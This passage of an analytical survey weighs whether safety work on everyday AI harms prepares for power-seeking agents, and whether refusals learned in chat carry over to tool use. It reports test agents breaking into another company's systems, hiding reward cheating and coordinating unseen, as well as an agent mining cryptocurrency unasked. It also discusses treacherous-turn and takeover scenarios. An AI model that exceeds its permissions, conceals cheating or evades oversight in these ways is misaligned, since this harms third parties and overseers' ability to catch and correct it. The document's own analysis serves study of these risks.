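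Rewriting prompts takes less work because it needs no retraining. If a generator shows women in 10% of pictures of engineers, adding the word "female" to about 22% of the prompts would raise women's share to 30%, assuming the generator always follows the instruction. The model itself doesn't change, so anyone who uses it without the rewriting gets the old skew. Adjustments for diversity can also go wrong when the context calls for something else. In 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after its attempt to show a range of people produced racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers.

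Both methods require someone to choose the right share of women in the pictures and count the results. There is no comparable target for an agent's plan to acquire more computing power, so experience with rebalancing pictures is unlikely to help much with power-seeking.

### Which everyday harms share a cause with power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attributes the danger of power-seeking to agents with problematic objectives. An everyday harm has the same cause if it comes from a system pursuing an objective that leaves out something people want.

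| Everyday harm | Main cause | Shared with power-seeking? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters users instead of correcting them | Training rewards approval | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes files that are in its way | Its goal ignores side effects | Yes |
| Face-analysis software misjudges darker-skinned women | Too few examples in training | Partly, since behaviour learned in one setting fails in another |
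| A generator draws engineers as men | It reproduces a skew in its data | No |
| A chatbot writes a scam letter | It serves a user with a harmful goal | Mostly no |

Helping to write a scam letter is almost the reverse of power-seeking. A model that always obeyed its user would never resist being switched off, but it would also help any criminal who asked. Teaching it to refuse is useful preparation for a different disaster, in which someone uses AI to make a weapon, because the two kinds of request look alike. This training helps against power-seeking only if the model learns something more general, such as respecting limits even when breaking them would complete the task. Finding out whether that happens requires experiments on agents.

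Working on flattery is probably better practice for dealing with power-seeking agents than working on discrimination, even though flattery seems a minor problem by comparison. Preparing for agents can therefore mean prioritising different everyday harms than a concern for justice would. A funder who wants to prepare for agents might fund studies of chatbots that tell users what they want to hear, while one who wants to help people treated unfairly might fund audits of hiring software.

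### Audits, incident reports and legal powers

The same institutions can be useful against both kinds of harm even if the harms have nothing in common technically. A regulator that can demand a company's test results, inspect its systems and order it to stop using them can do so for a biased hiring tool or an agent that copies passwords. It can also learn from everyday cases how companies delay or hide information.

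Incident reports catch rare failures that tests miss. Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers use the agent for 10 million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times daily, and a few reports would be enough to start an investigation. But users have to notice the failure, which would be much harder if the agent hid its actions. A reporting system also needs staff who can distinguish a software fault from a warning of something worse.

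Training those staff takes less time than people might expect. Cotra thought a good software engineer could learn enough about machine learning in six to twelve months to contribute to the work she proposed. An auditor trained to compare error rates between men and women would still need new skills to examine an agent that might behave differently when observed.

*Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* summarises a case for making companies disclose how they train their models. Disclosure would give companies a stronger incentive to reduce risks and give outsiders more information to hold them accountable. For example, Anthropic's figures on its workers show that about 20 people supplied most of the judgements. An auditor who knows this can ask who they were and which harms they might have overlooked.

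Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that fairness, accountability and transparency could become matters of existential safety. Most failures in these areas don't physically endanger anyone today. But if AI comes to affect the world much more, the ethics of the institutions that govern it could affect whether humanity survives, just as badly run institutions can threaten public safety now. This gives people worried about extinction a reason to support accountability even if biased pictures and power-seeking have different causes.

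Legal powers probably carry over best from everyday harms to existential risk from AI agents. Tests are the hardest to carry over because they depend on access to the system. Raji and Buolamwini could check face-analysis software by submitting photographs to a public product, but nobody outside a company can test an agent it uses only internally unless the company agrees or the law requires it.

### Safeguards that fail on stronger systems

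In ARCHES, Critch and Krueger agree that solutions to present safety problems could help with existential safety if they continue to work on more capable systems. But they warn that if the solutions don't, their success today could create a false sense of security.

A company might release an agent only if it puts the chance of a disaster below 1%. Without safety training, it estimates the chance at 20% and waits. The training then removes every failure in its tests, so the company lowers its estimate to 0.5% and releases the agent. If the training doesn't work outside the tests, the real chance is still 20%, and the training has led the company to take a risk it would otherwise have avoided.

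The worst case Cotra considers is a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it has to, then does harm once it can get away with it. She admits that her proposed projects aren't designed to prevent this, but expects milder versions to appear first, when researchers can still study them. In her later essay *Without specific countermeasures*, she argues that training a powerful model on human feedback across many varied tasks would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers added specific protections. The two positions are compatible because researchers can learn a great deal from practising with human feedback, even if relying on it alone would be dangerous.

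Defenders of feedback training add that abandoning it wouldn't force developers to find a deeper solution. Developers would instead hide bad behaviour with filters and longer prompts, which could create just as much false confidence. Researchers can also keep versions of a model without harmlessness training and study what the training changes. These are good arguments against stopping the research, but they do little to help a regulator decide whether to trust a company's safeguards. The warning in ARCHES applies most strongly to that decision, and Critch and Krueger treat which methods will work on stronger systems as an important research problem.

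### Making AI more useful, and therefore faster

Some safety researchers worry that this preparation makes the danger arrive sooner. A model that follows instructions and rarely insults anyone is easier to sell, and the income pays for more powerful models. Harmlessness training can also come with gains in ability. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, training for helpfulness and harmlessness made small models worse at standard language tests but large ones better. It also made large models that already specialised in code better at programming. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that some of their findings might help developers improve AI without regard for safety.

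Cotra replied in 2021 that, by her rough estimate, the world spent about 100 times as much on AI in general as on the kind of work she proposed. A dollar for that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI by the same proportion as it expanded the safety research. She thought this unlikely, though she accepted that impressive demonstrations were more likely to attract investors than written arguments were.

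ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the objection more persuasive. Critics held feedback training responsible for much of its success, and therefore for the race it started between Google and Microsoft. Defenders answered that the simple chat interface mattered more, that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would soon have adopted feedback training anyway. They also argued that keeping AI awkward to use would only make people underestimate it for longer and then invest more suddenly.

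If companies were about to adopt feedback training anyway, safety researchers can't take much credit for its benefits, which weakens the case for preparation too. Paul Christiano led a 2020 project at OpenAI on training models to summarise text, and Cotra thought a comparable study might have taken another year or so without him. If so, his work gave safety researchers an extra year to study the method and companies an extra year to profit from it.

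The objection is much weaker against audits, incident reports and measurements of bias, since none of these makes a model noticeably more capable. It is strongest against research that a company would pay for as product development.

Besides speeding up progress, safety methods could be misused. Askell and colleagues point out that their methods work with any set of values, so a government could use them to make a model refuse to discuss the government's crimes. ARCHES asks researchers to consider such misuse in advance, and discusses possible harmful effects for each of the 29 lines of research it describes.

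### When a safety test measures general ability

Work on everyday harms can also appear to prepare people for dangerous agents when it has only benefited from better models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this might happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general ability, based on the pattern that explained most of the differences between the models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then measured how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their rankings on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tended to be less safe.

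| What the test measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 29% |
| Avoiding power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −46% |
| Not repeating a user's opinions back (Sycophancy) | −67% |

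For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 82% between the maths sections of two American college entrance exams, which are supposed to test the same thing. A developer could therefore report progress on the first three safety tests just by building a larger model. That progress might still help users, but it would be weak evidence that the developer had learned how to make AI safer.

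This objection is stronger against tests of alignment with human preferences than against most tests of bias. One exception is a version of the bias test BBQ in which the text makes the correct answer clear. Scores on that version have a 77% correlation with general capability. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for reporting results on it as evidence of safety, although BBQ includes it only as a comparison for the ambiguous questions. More capable models did worse on tests of flattery, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear by itself. This supports the idea that working on flattery is good practice for more serious problems.

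A low correlation doesn't make a test good, since a test that gave random results would have one too. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may have changed. Ren and colleagues also criticize research on supervising more capable AI, because two datasets it commonly uses, GPQA and QuALITY, correlate with general ability at 78% and 89%. Cotra's sandwiching exercise can avoid this problem if researchers keep the same model and change only the supervision method.

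The same comparison would help with everyday harms. Suppose the rate of harmful answers is 20 percentage points lower for a company's new assistant than for its old one. If the rate would have been 18 points lower even without the extra safety training, the training accounts for only 2 points, and the company can cite at most those 2 points as evidence of preparation for powerful agents.

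## How likely existential harm from agents is

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, often called P(doom), cover almost the whole possible range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. People this far apart may still agree about a good deal, because the worry about agents combines three claims:

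- Agents act outside the scope people have permitted.
- Agents gain resources because these help with other goals.
- Agents could do this on a scale that people couldn't reverse.

Each claim goes further than the one before and has weaker evidence. The incidents of 2026 are mostly relevant to the first claim, but existential harm depends on the third.

### Acting outside permitted scope

The best-known case is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when some of them broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed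 to be learning how the test's scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

The agents went far beyond what OpenAI had permitted. But they were in contact with one another, so the case is closer to one failure with 700 participants than to 700 separate failures, and it is weak evidence of how often agents do such things.

Repeated tests give a better idea of frequency. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in August 2026 that it had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8% of the runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4% to 14%. Unsanctioned actions are not necessarily harmful, and the rate may be different in everyday use, where the tasks and safeguards differ.

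Breakthrough Journal offers a sceptical reading of the Hugging Face case. Its two writers, who come from debates about climate change and nuclear power and claim no special knowledge of AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They explain the break-in by how OpenAI trained and tested the agents:

1. During training, cheating that nobody detected earned a reward, so the agents learned both to cheat and to cover it up.
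2. In the test, OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget.
3. OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products, and it ran the agents in a poorly secured sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the outside world.

A simple calculation shows why the impossible tasks matter. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a task and loses 1 point if its developers catch it cheating. If cheating always works when nobody notices, and developers catch a fraction d of it, cheating earns on average

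(1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d

An agent that can pass a task honestly 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average from honest work, so developers need to catch only 20% of its cheating to remove the incentive to cheat. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so developers have to catch at least half. Supervision that is good enough for ordinary tasks can therefore fail on impossible ones.

This explanation is plausible, but it supports the first claim, that agents exceed their permissions. They can do so without being conscious or having a will of their own. Rewarding the wrong behaviour is also a standard reason to expect an agent's goals to conflict with what people want. Developers can't penalise cheating they don't detect, so the fault is likely to recur in some form even at careful companies.

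Breakthrough Journal's better point is that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. It compares the tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft until something fails. Such flights are not a sound basis for estimating the accident rate of airliners. But a test flight isn't supposed to damage somebody else's property, and one of these tests reached another company's computers.

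The magazine also calls misalignment an incoherent idea. People apply the word both to a model that follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and to one that ignores an instruction not to hack a website. They also disagree about whose wishes a model should serve. That is a fair complaint about the word, but testers can count unsanctioned actions without settling what humanity wants, as long as they have a list of what the agent was allowed to do.

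The evidence for the first claim is therefore strong for agents being tested but much weaker for products in ordinary use, where it consists largely of individual reports.

### Gaining resources for other ends

Access to another organisation's computers is a resource, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face gained it without being asked to. If METR is right about their aim, they broke in to get information about the scoring. This fits the second claim in a limited way, since the access was a means to something else.

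Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek resources that help with almost any goal, but information about one test's scorer is useful for little except that test. The agents also already had nearly all the computing power they could use, so the case can't show whether they would have tried to get more.

A report about ROME, an agent developed by a team linked to Alibaba, seems closer to the prediction. During training, ROME reportedly used some of its hardware to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. The report comes from the developers, who had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing fault, but their account is weaker evidence than an outside investigation would be.

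Mining cryptocurrency turns computing power into money, which would help with many goals. The electricity would cost the same whatever the agent's reason for mining, but the mining would count as power-seeking only if the agent did it because the money was useful for something else. Language models learn from text in which people describe mining on other people's servers, so ROME might have reproduced a familiar sequence of actions without any plan for the money.

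By changing the situation, researchers could test whether an agent mines cryptocurrency as part of a plan or out of habit. If money can't help with the task, an agent that plans should stop mining, while one that repeats a habit should continue. If developers block one way of getting money, an agent that plans should look for another. The ROME report shows that an agent can take resources unasked, but researchers would need results from tests like these to explain why.

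Whether an agent is acting from habit or planning affects how worried people should be about more capable agents. Developers can probably train away a habit once they notice it, whereas an agent that plans may find routes they haven't thought of. But the two can overlap. Breakthrough Journal accepts that agents applied tactics they had learned in training to new contexts, and that success reinforced those tactics. An agent with a learned habit of getting more access when stuck could behave much like one that works this out each time.

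The second claim has some support, but only from two cases, and both are ambiguous. Neither shows an agent building up money, computing power or influence over a long period.

### Whether people could reverse it

Nobody has observed the third claim come true, so the evidence consists of arguments, scenarios and expert judgement.

Scenarios help identify what an agent would have to do to cause extinction. Breakthrough Journal discusses a 2025 study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to rule out ways AI might do so. RAND ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone, though it could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. It considered extinction through global warming plausible, because AI might secretly produce very potent greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The magazine asks why an AI that could secretly take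 over so much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

A partial answer is that the material for warheads is scarcer and more closely guarded than industrial chemicals. But the harder step in both scenarios is gaining secret control of a large part of industry, and breaking into one company's computers is very far from that.

Field's survey helps show which of the three claims experts disagree about. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements directly concern the dispute.

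| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two broad views, seeing AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Those who expect AI to remain a tool also tend to think that people can switch it off and that others exaggerate the risk. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect a drive for self-preservation, but far more likely to doubt that people could switch AI off. The groups therefore seem to disagree more about whether people could stop power-seeking agents,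 and how soon the question will arise, than about whether agents will seek power.

These averages are only a rough guide. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge that Field also belonged to. People who answer a survey about AI safety may also differ from the 90% who didn't reply.

Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. He suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and those who find the arguments weak have less reason to stay in the field, so the survey can't show whether knowledge leads to concern or the reverse. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers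 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### What 272 experts estimated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify and compare different AI harms. Its estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The rounds took place between September and November 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

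The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and the panellists estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that both would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

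The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm they considered comparable in one of eight other areas. Examples of such harm include a global collapse of democracy and a total surveillance state.

| | Unfair discrimination | AI pursuing its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Panellists with relevant expertise | 100 | 125 |
| Catastrophe specific to this harm | Systemic oppression at global scale | None, so panellists used the general thresholds |
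| Chance by 2030 if practices don't change | More than 5% | About 17% |
| Chance by 2030 with pragmatic efforts | More than 5% | 9% |

"AI pursuing its own goals" covers much more than a takeover. One panellist described a coding agent that reportedly deleted part of a company's live database while working through a list of subtasks. The panellist had seen the story on social media and thought the damage might have been thousands of dollars, but said the same mistake in a database of airline passengers would cause chaos. If the story is true, it is also a small exception to the rule that agents misbehave only in tests.

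The panellists gave different reasons for their ratings of this risk. One expected that by 2030 AI would be able to complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a long attack on power or water systems. Another expected smaller kinds of damage from many limited agents, each pursuing a narrow goal such as higher profits. A third thought current AI tools weren't advanced enough to create their own goals.

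The experts thought that pragmatic efforts would cut the risk from AI pursuing its own goals by about half, from 17% to 9%. The researchers deliberately left these efforts vague, so one panellist may have imagined a few safety tests and another strict laws. The estimates therefore don't show which precautions the panel expected to help.

### Why discrimination passed 5%

Experts gave discrimination more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, mostly because the scale let a harm qualify as catastrophic in any of ten ways. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, experts who thought several types of harm were possible had to use the highest severity level among them. Discrimination could therefore reach the top level through any one of deaths, financial losses or oppression.

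Money is the easiest route. One panellist thought that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that comes to

5 × $20 billion = $100 billion

which is exactly where the catastrophic level begins. The same panellist gave graver examples too, including governments that choose to use biased AI against minorities such as the Uyghurs. Someone who had deliberate state persecution in mind could reasonably give a much higher figure than someone thinking about hiring software.

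The financial threshold is also low compared with the one for deaths. Treating $100 billion and a million deaths as equally severe values each life at $100,000, while governments in rich countries often use several million dollars when deciding which safety measures to fund. A loss of $100 billion would be very large, but it is only 0.1% of the world's annual output of about $100 trillion, and few people would call it a catastrophe for humanity. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after experts in a trial pointed out that some harms already exceeded that.

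The figures are also averages, so a minority of experts can raise them considerably. If 90 of 100 experts thought a catastrophe impossible and ten gave it a 50% chance, the average would be 5%. At least one panellist who works on fairness divided all 100 points between the middle level and the one above it, leaving none for catastrophe. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

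The top level has no upper limit, so it puts a million deaths in the same category as the extinction of 8.2 billion people. A funder therefore can't conclude from the 9% and 5% figures that the two risks are of similar importance. The study supports the view that many experts expect very serious harm from AI soon, and from many sources. It can't show how much of the 9% is extinction, how much is a permanent loss of control, and how much is an expensive computer failure.

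### Forecasts of extinction

Forecasts of outcomes with far more deaths give much lower figures. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results appeared in 2023, participants estimated roughly a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity. Those tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

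The tournament figures are consistent with one another. A 3% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century comes to about 0.2% in five years, which is within the range for 2030. Much of the gap between those forecasts and the Delphi panel's 17% probably comes from the tournament's threshold, which was 800 times as many deaths.

The rest of the difference between estimates may come from who answered. Experts on a danger often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. People who choose to study a risk are likely to take it seriously, and Saeri and colleagues warn that those who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts. On the other hand, a good record of predicting elections or oil prices a year ahead doesn't prove that someone can predict a new technology over 75 years, and nobody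 has a record of predicting human extinction.

Surveys of AI researchers are less selective but use vaguer questions. In a survey of thousands of authors from a leading conference by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes from AI progress. Field warns that even results from a few years ago may no longer be valid, because ChatGPT changed how researchers saw progress. The tournament and the AI Impacts survey both came before the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of what people used to think than of the present risk.

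These figures leave the probability of extinction very uncertain, but claims that it is nearly certain or impossible are hard to defend, because most of the experts and forecasters who have given a figure disagree with both. The figures give much less reason to prefer one estimate over another between 0.1% and 10%, although that range is wide enough to change how preventing extinction compares with other causes.

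### Whether people would have many chances to intervene

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction because it would first have to pass a series of "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. Three of the writers are researchers in Montreal and one is a vice president at Google. They conclude that extinction by AI shouldn't be a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, though they don't claim it is impossible and they support some research on it.

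They start with the ways one species has driven another extinct: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment. They say none of these applies to AI at present.

- AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, chips and networks. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robotics is developing far more slowly than software.
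- AI can't hunt people unless someone gives it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be alarming even if the AI weren't very intelligent.
- AI affects the climate mainly through the electricity it uses, and people decide how much to build, since "data centers do not build themselves."

A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it depended on people and try to preserve them. The writers accept that it might manipulate people into helping it, but think the best defence is to deal with the scams and false information that AI already produces.

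The argument gives a good reason to doubt sudden extinction. An economy that runs without human workers would take a long time to build, and people would see it happening. An agent that killed everyone before then would soon lose its electricity. If agents have to wait decades for robots, people can use that time to learn from smaller failures.

AI's need for human workers would be much less reassuring about a permanent loss of control than about extinction. A farmer who depends on cattle has every reason to keep them alive but still controls them. AI could likewise preserve the workers it needed while leaving them without any say in their future, which also counts as existential harm.

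Richards and colleagues' argument also depends on people using the checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a checkpoint helps only if people recognise it in time and manage to act on it. Both can be difficult. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them, so people did intervene before anything irreversible happened. But they intervened a week after the attack, even though the agents belonged to the company that was supposed to be watching them.

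People who see a checkpoint may still have reasons to pass it. Humans control each new data centre, but a company that stops building while its rivals continue may lose customers to them. The Delphi panel ranked competition between developers and states among the five most severe risks, and gave it a 16.6% chance of contributing to a catastrophe by 2030 if practices don't change. One panellist expected companies to release models even when they privately thought great harm was probable. In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people pass every checkpoint willingly because each step makes someone better off.

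Competition also means that the checkpoints may fail together. Suppose there are four, and people have a 70% chance of stopping dangerous AI at each one. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance that it gets past them all is

0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance of a race so intense that nobody stops at any checkpoint. The total probability rises to about 21%, and adding more checkpoints would hardly reduce it. So the number of checkpoints matters less than whether the same pressure could make all of them fail.

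Some of the warning signs are also closer than when the essay appeared, soon after the May 2023 statement on extinction. Breakthrough Journal notes that militaries are already developing autonomous weapons. One Delphi panellist guessed that drones using AI had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. These weapons don't fully meet the essay's condition for alarm because they aren't weapons of mass destruction, but people have mostly responded to them by building more.

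The argument is strongest as a plan, which would require governments to decide in advance what would count as a warning and how they would respond. For example, they could agree that no agent may control a weapon of mass destruction, or that a developer must stop a test when an agent leaves its permitted environment. Making these decisions takes research on extreme risks before the checkpoint arrives, so the plan requires some of the work that the argument's supporters want to postpone.

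### Whether stated probabilities can guide policy

Breakthrough Journal is sceptical of discussing P(doom) at all. Its writers have learned from predictions of environmental disaster to distrust figures that look precise and empirical but depend on assumptions few people have examined. They prefer to study each pathway to catastrophe closely. They expect most new risks to resemble old ones, and the remedies to be less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose.

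Estimates of existential harm from agents are sensitive to small differences in judgement. Such harm requires five conditions to all hold, from agents working unsupervised for long periods to a loss that is worldwide and permanent. If someone gives each condition the same chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the overall estimate is that chance raised to the fifth power, so small differences in it compound.

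| Chance given to each condition | Chance of existential harm |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.03% |

Two people who choose 40% and 60% for each condition disagree only modestly about any one of them, but one ends up with eight times the other's estimate. No existing data could show who is right about most of the conditions. A figure such as 8% therefore describes a person's beliefs, not a measured rate like an aircraft's accident rate. Saeri and colleagues say the same about their own results.

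People can also combine such figures in misleading ways. The Delphi panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if practices don't change. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way. The panel did not estimate the combined chance, and the outcomes are probably linked. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under two headings.

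Governments still have to act on some judgement of the probability, but they don't have to wait for experts to agree. Under the risk-management rule that Price uses, a precaution is worth taking once the probability passes a threshold set by the precaution's cost and the size of the loss it guards against. If all reasonable estimates fall on the same side of that threshold, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

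The case for secure test environments hardly depends on estimates of extinction risk. Even someone who thinks extinction by AI is impossible has reason to require them, because agents have already broken out of a badly secured environment and into another company's computers. By contrast, a worldwide ban on advanced AI would give up large benefits, so the case for it depends heavily on whether the chance of extinction is closer to 10% or to 0.01%.

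Forecasts about the separate conditions would be more useful than another estimate of P(doom), since events can prove them right or wrong within a few years. A forecaster could estimate the chance that an agent will run outside its developer's control for a month before anyone notices, or that one will keep money or computing power after its task is finished. If such things happened in ordinary use, people with low estimates would have a reason to raise them, and if agents became much more capable without any of this happening, people with high estimates would have a reason to lower theirs.

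## Whether training against everyday harms carries over to agents

A chatbot that refuses to write a scam letter might still send one if it had an email account. In that case, harmlessness training would have taught it to refuse in words but not to avoid the harm, and would be poor preparation for acting as an agent. Researchers can check this by measuring carry-over, the extent to which a safeguard trained or tested in one setting works in another. Experiments show that refusals learned in chat carry over to agents only in part, and that the amount varies a great deal between models. Other experiments have found that training a model on one narrow fault can change its behaviour on many unrelated subjects, which gives some support to the argument that training against everyday harms helps prepare for the risks from agents.

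### The same request in chat and with tools

Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), in *AgentHarm*, wrote 110 openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a fake passport, and gave models simulated tools for carrying them out. They then rewrote some of the tasks as requests that a model could answer without tools. These are the refusal rates when nobody tried to get around the models' safeguards:

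| Model | Refused as an agent | Refused in chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 88.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 93.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 95.5% |

All four models refused less often as agents, but the Claude models' refusal rates were less than a tenth lower with tools than without them. The sample was also small. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks. If so, each Claude model refused only three fewer tasks as an agent, and GPT-4o refused ten fewer.

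An agent's refusal rate also depends on what people ask it to do, so a rate measured on one set of tasks may not hold for another. In *SafeArena* (2025), which tested agents that browse the web, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of harmful tasks, a far smaller share than in AgentHarm. Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused any.

The problem persists in newer models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with simulated tools from fields such as finance and medicine. It looked for runs in which a model tried to carry out a request and then refused it in its final message. In one, the model wrote that it had to follow data-protection rules while it queried clinical records and exported a document. All six models did this in some runs. There were still 219 such runs even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised.

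Someone who read only the messages would have counted those 219 runs as safe. But the number is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because most of the test requests used techniques for getting around refusals. It also measures contradiction rather than danger, since a model that never refused anything would have no contradictions.

In a closer comparison, *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five openly available models 384 harmful requests in chat, then matched versions of those requests with tools for jobs such as trading shares and changing students' grades. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke fixed rules, for example by lacking a required approval. These rules wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless runs.

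The important figure is how often a model made an unsafe call after refusing the matching request in chat. It ranged from 10% to 52%. To see how much the chat refusal helped, one also needs the rate for requests that the model *didn't* refuse in chat, which follows from the published totals. Qwen3 refused 75.3% of requests in chat, made unsafe calls on 51.9% of those, and made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all requests. If x is the rate for the requests it hadn't refused,

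0.753 × 0.519 + 0.247x = 0.544

so x is about 62%. The same calculation for every model gives the last column below.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, after refusing in chat | Unsafe with tools, after not refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

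The third column would contain only zeros if refusals carried over completely, and the last two columns would be the same if they didn't carry over at all. Llama and Gemma were about half as likely to make an unsafe call when they had refused the request in chat, so a good deal carried over. For Qwen3 the difference was 10 points, but much of that could be chance because there were only about 95 requests it didn't refuse. Models may also refuse the most blatant requests in both settings, which would make carry-over look stronger than it is.

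Command R appears to be the safest of the five, but mainly because it seldom used its tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Some of the gap may come from the wording, because the requests with tools named the tools to use and the chat requests didn't. The comparison also used models much weaker than the best commercial ones. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found the same pattern in models that read images as well as text, including commercial ones. Across three sets of tests, these models failed to refuse harmful requests more often when they used tools.

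### Why refusals weaken

One likely reason is that harmlessness training mostly compares written answers. The training data may include thousands of written refusals but few examples in which the right response is not to use a tool.

Long tasks further weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate, and the model focuses on reporting what the tools found. Showing the model the original request and image again before its final answer partly restored its tendency to refuse.

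Gupta and colleagues also identified a pattern of activity inside the models that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured its strength just before each model responded. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. Its strength also helped to predict unsafe calls. When a safe run was compared with an unsafe one, the unsafe run had the weaker pattern 76% to 86% of the time.

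However, restoring the pattern to the strength it has in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. The pattern therefore looks more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for preventing them.

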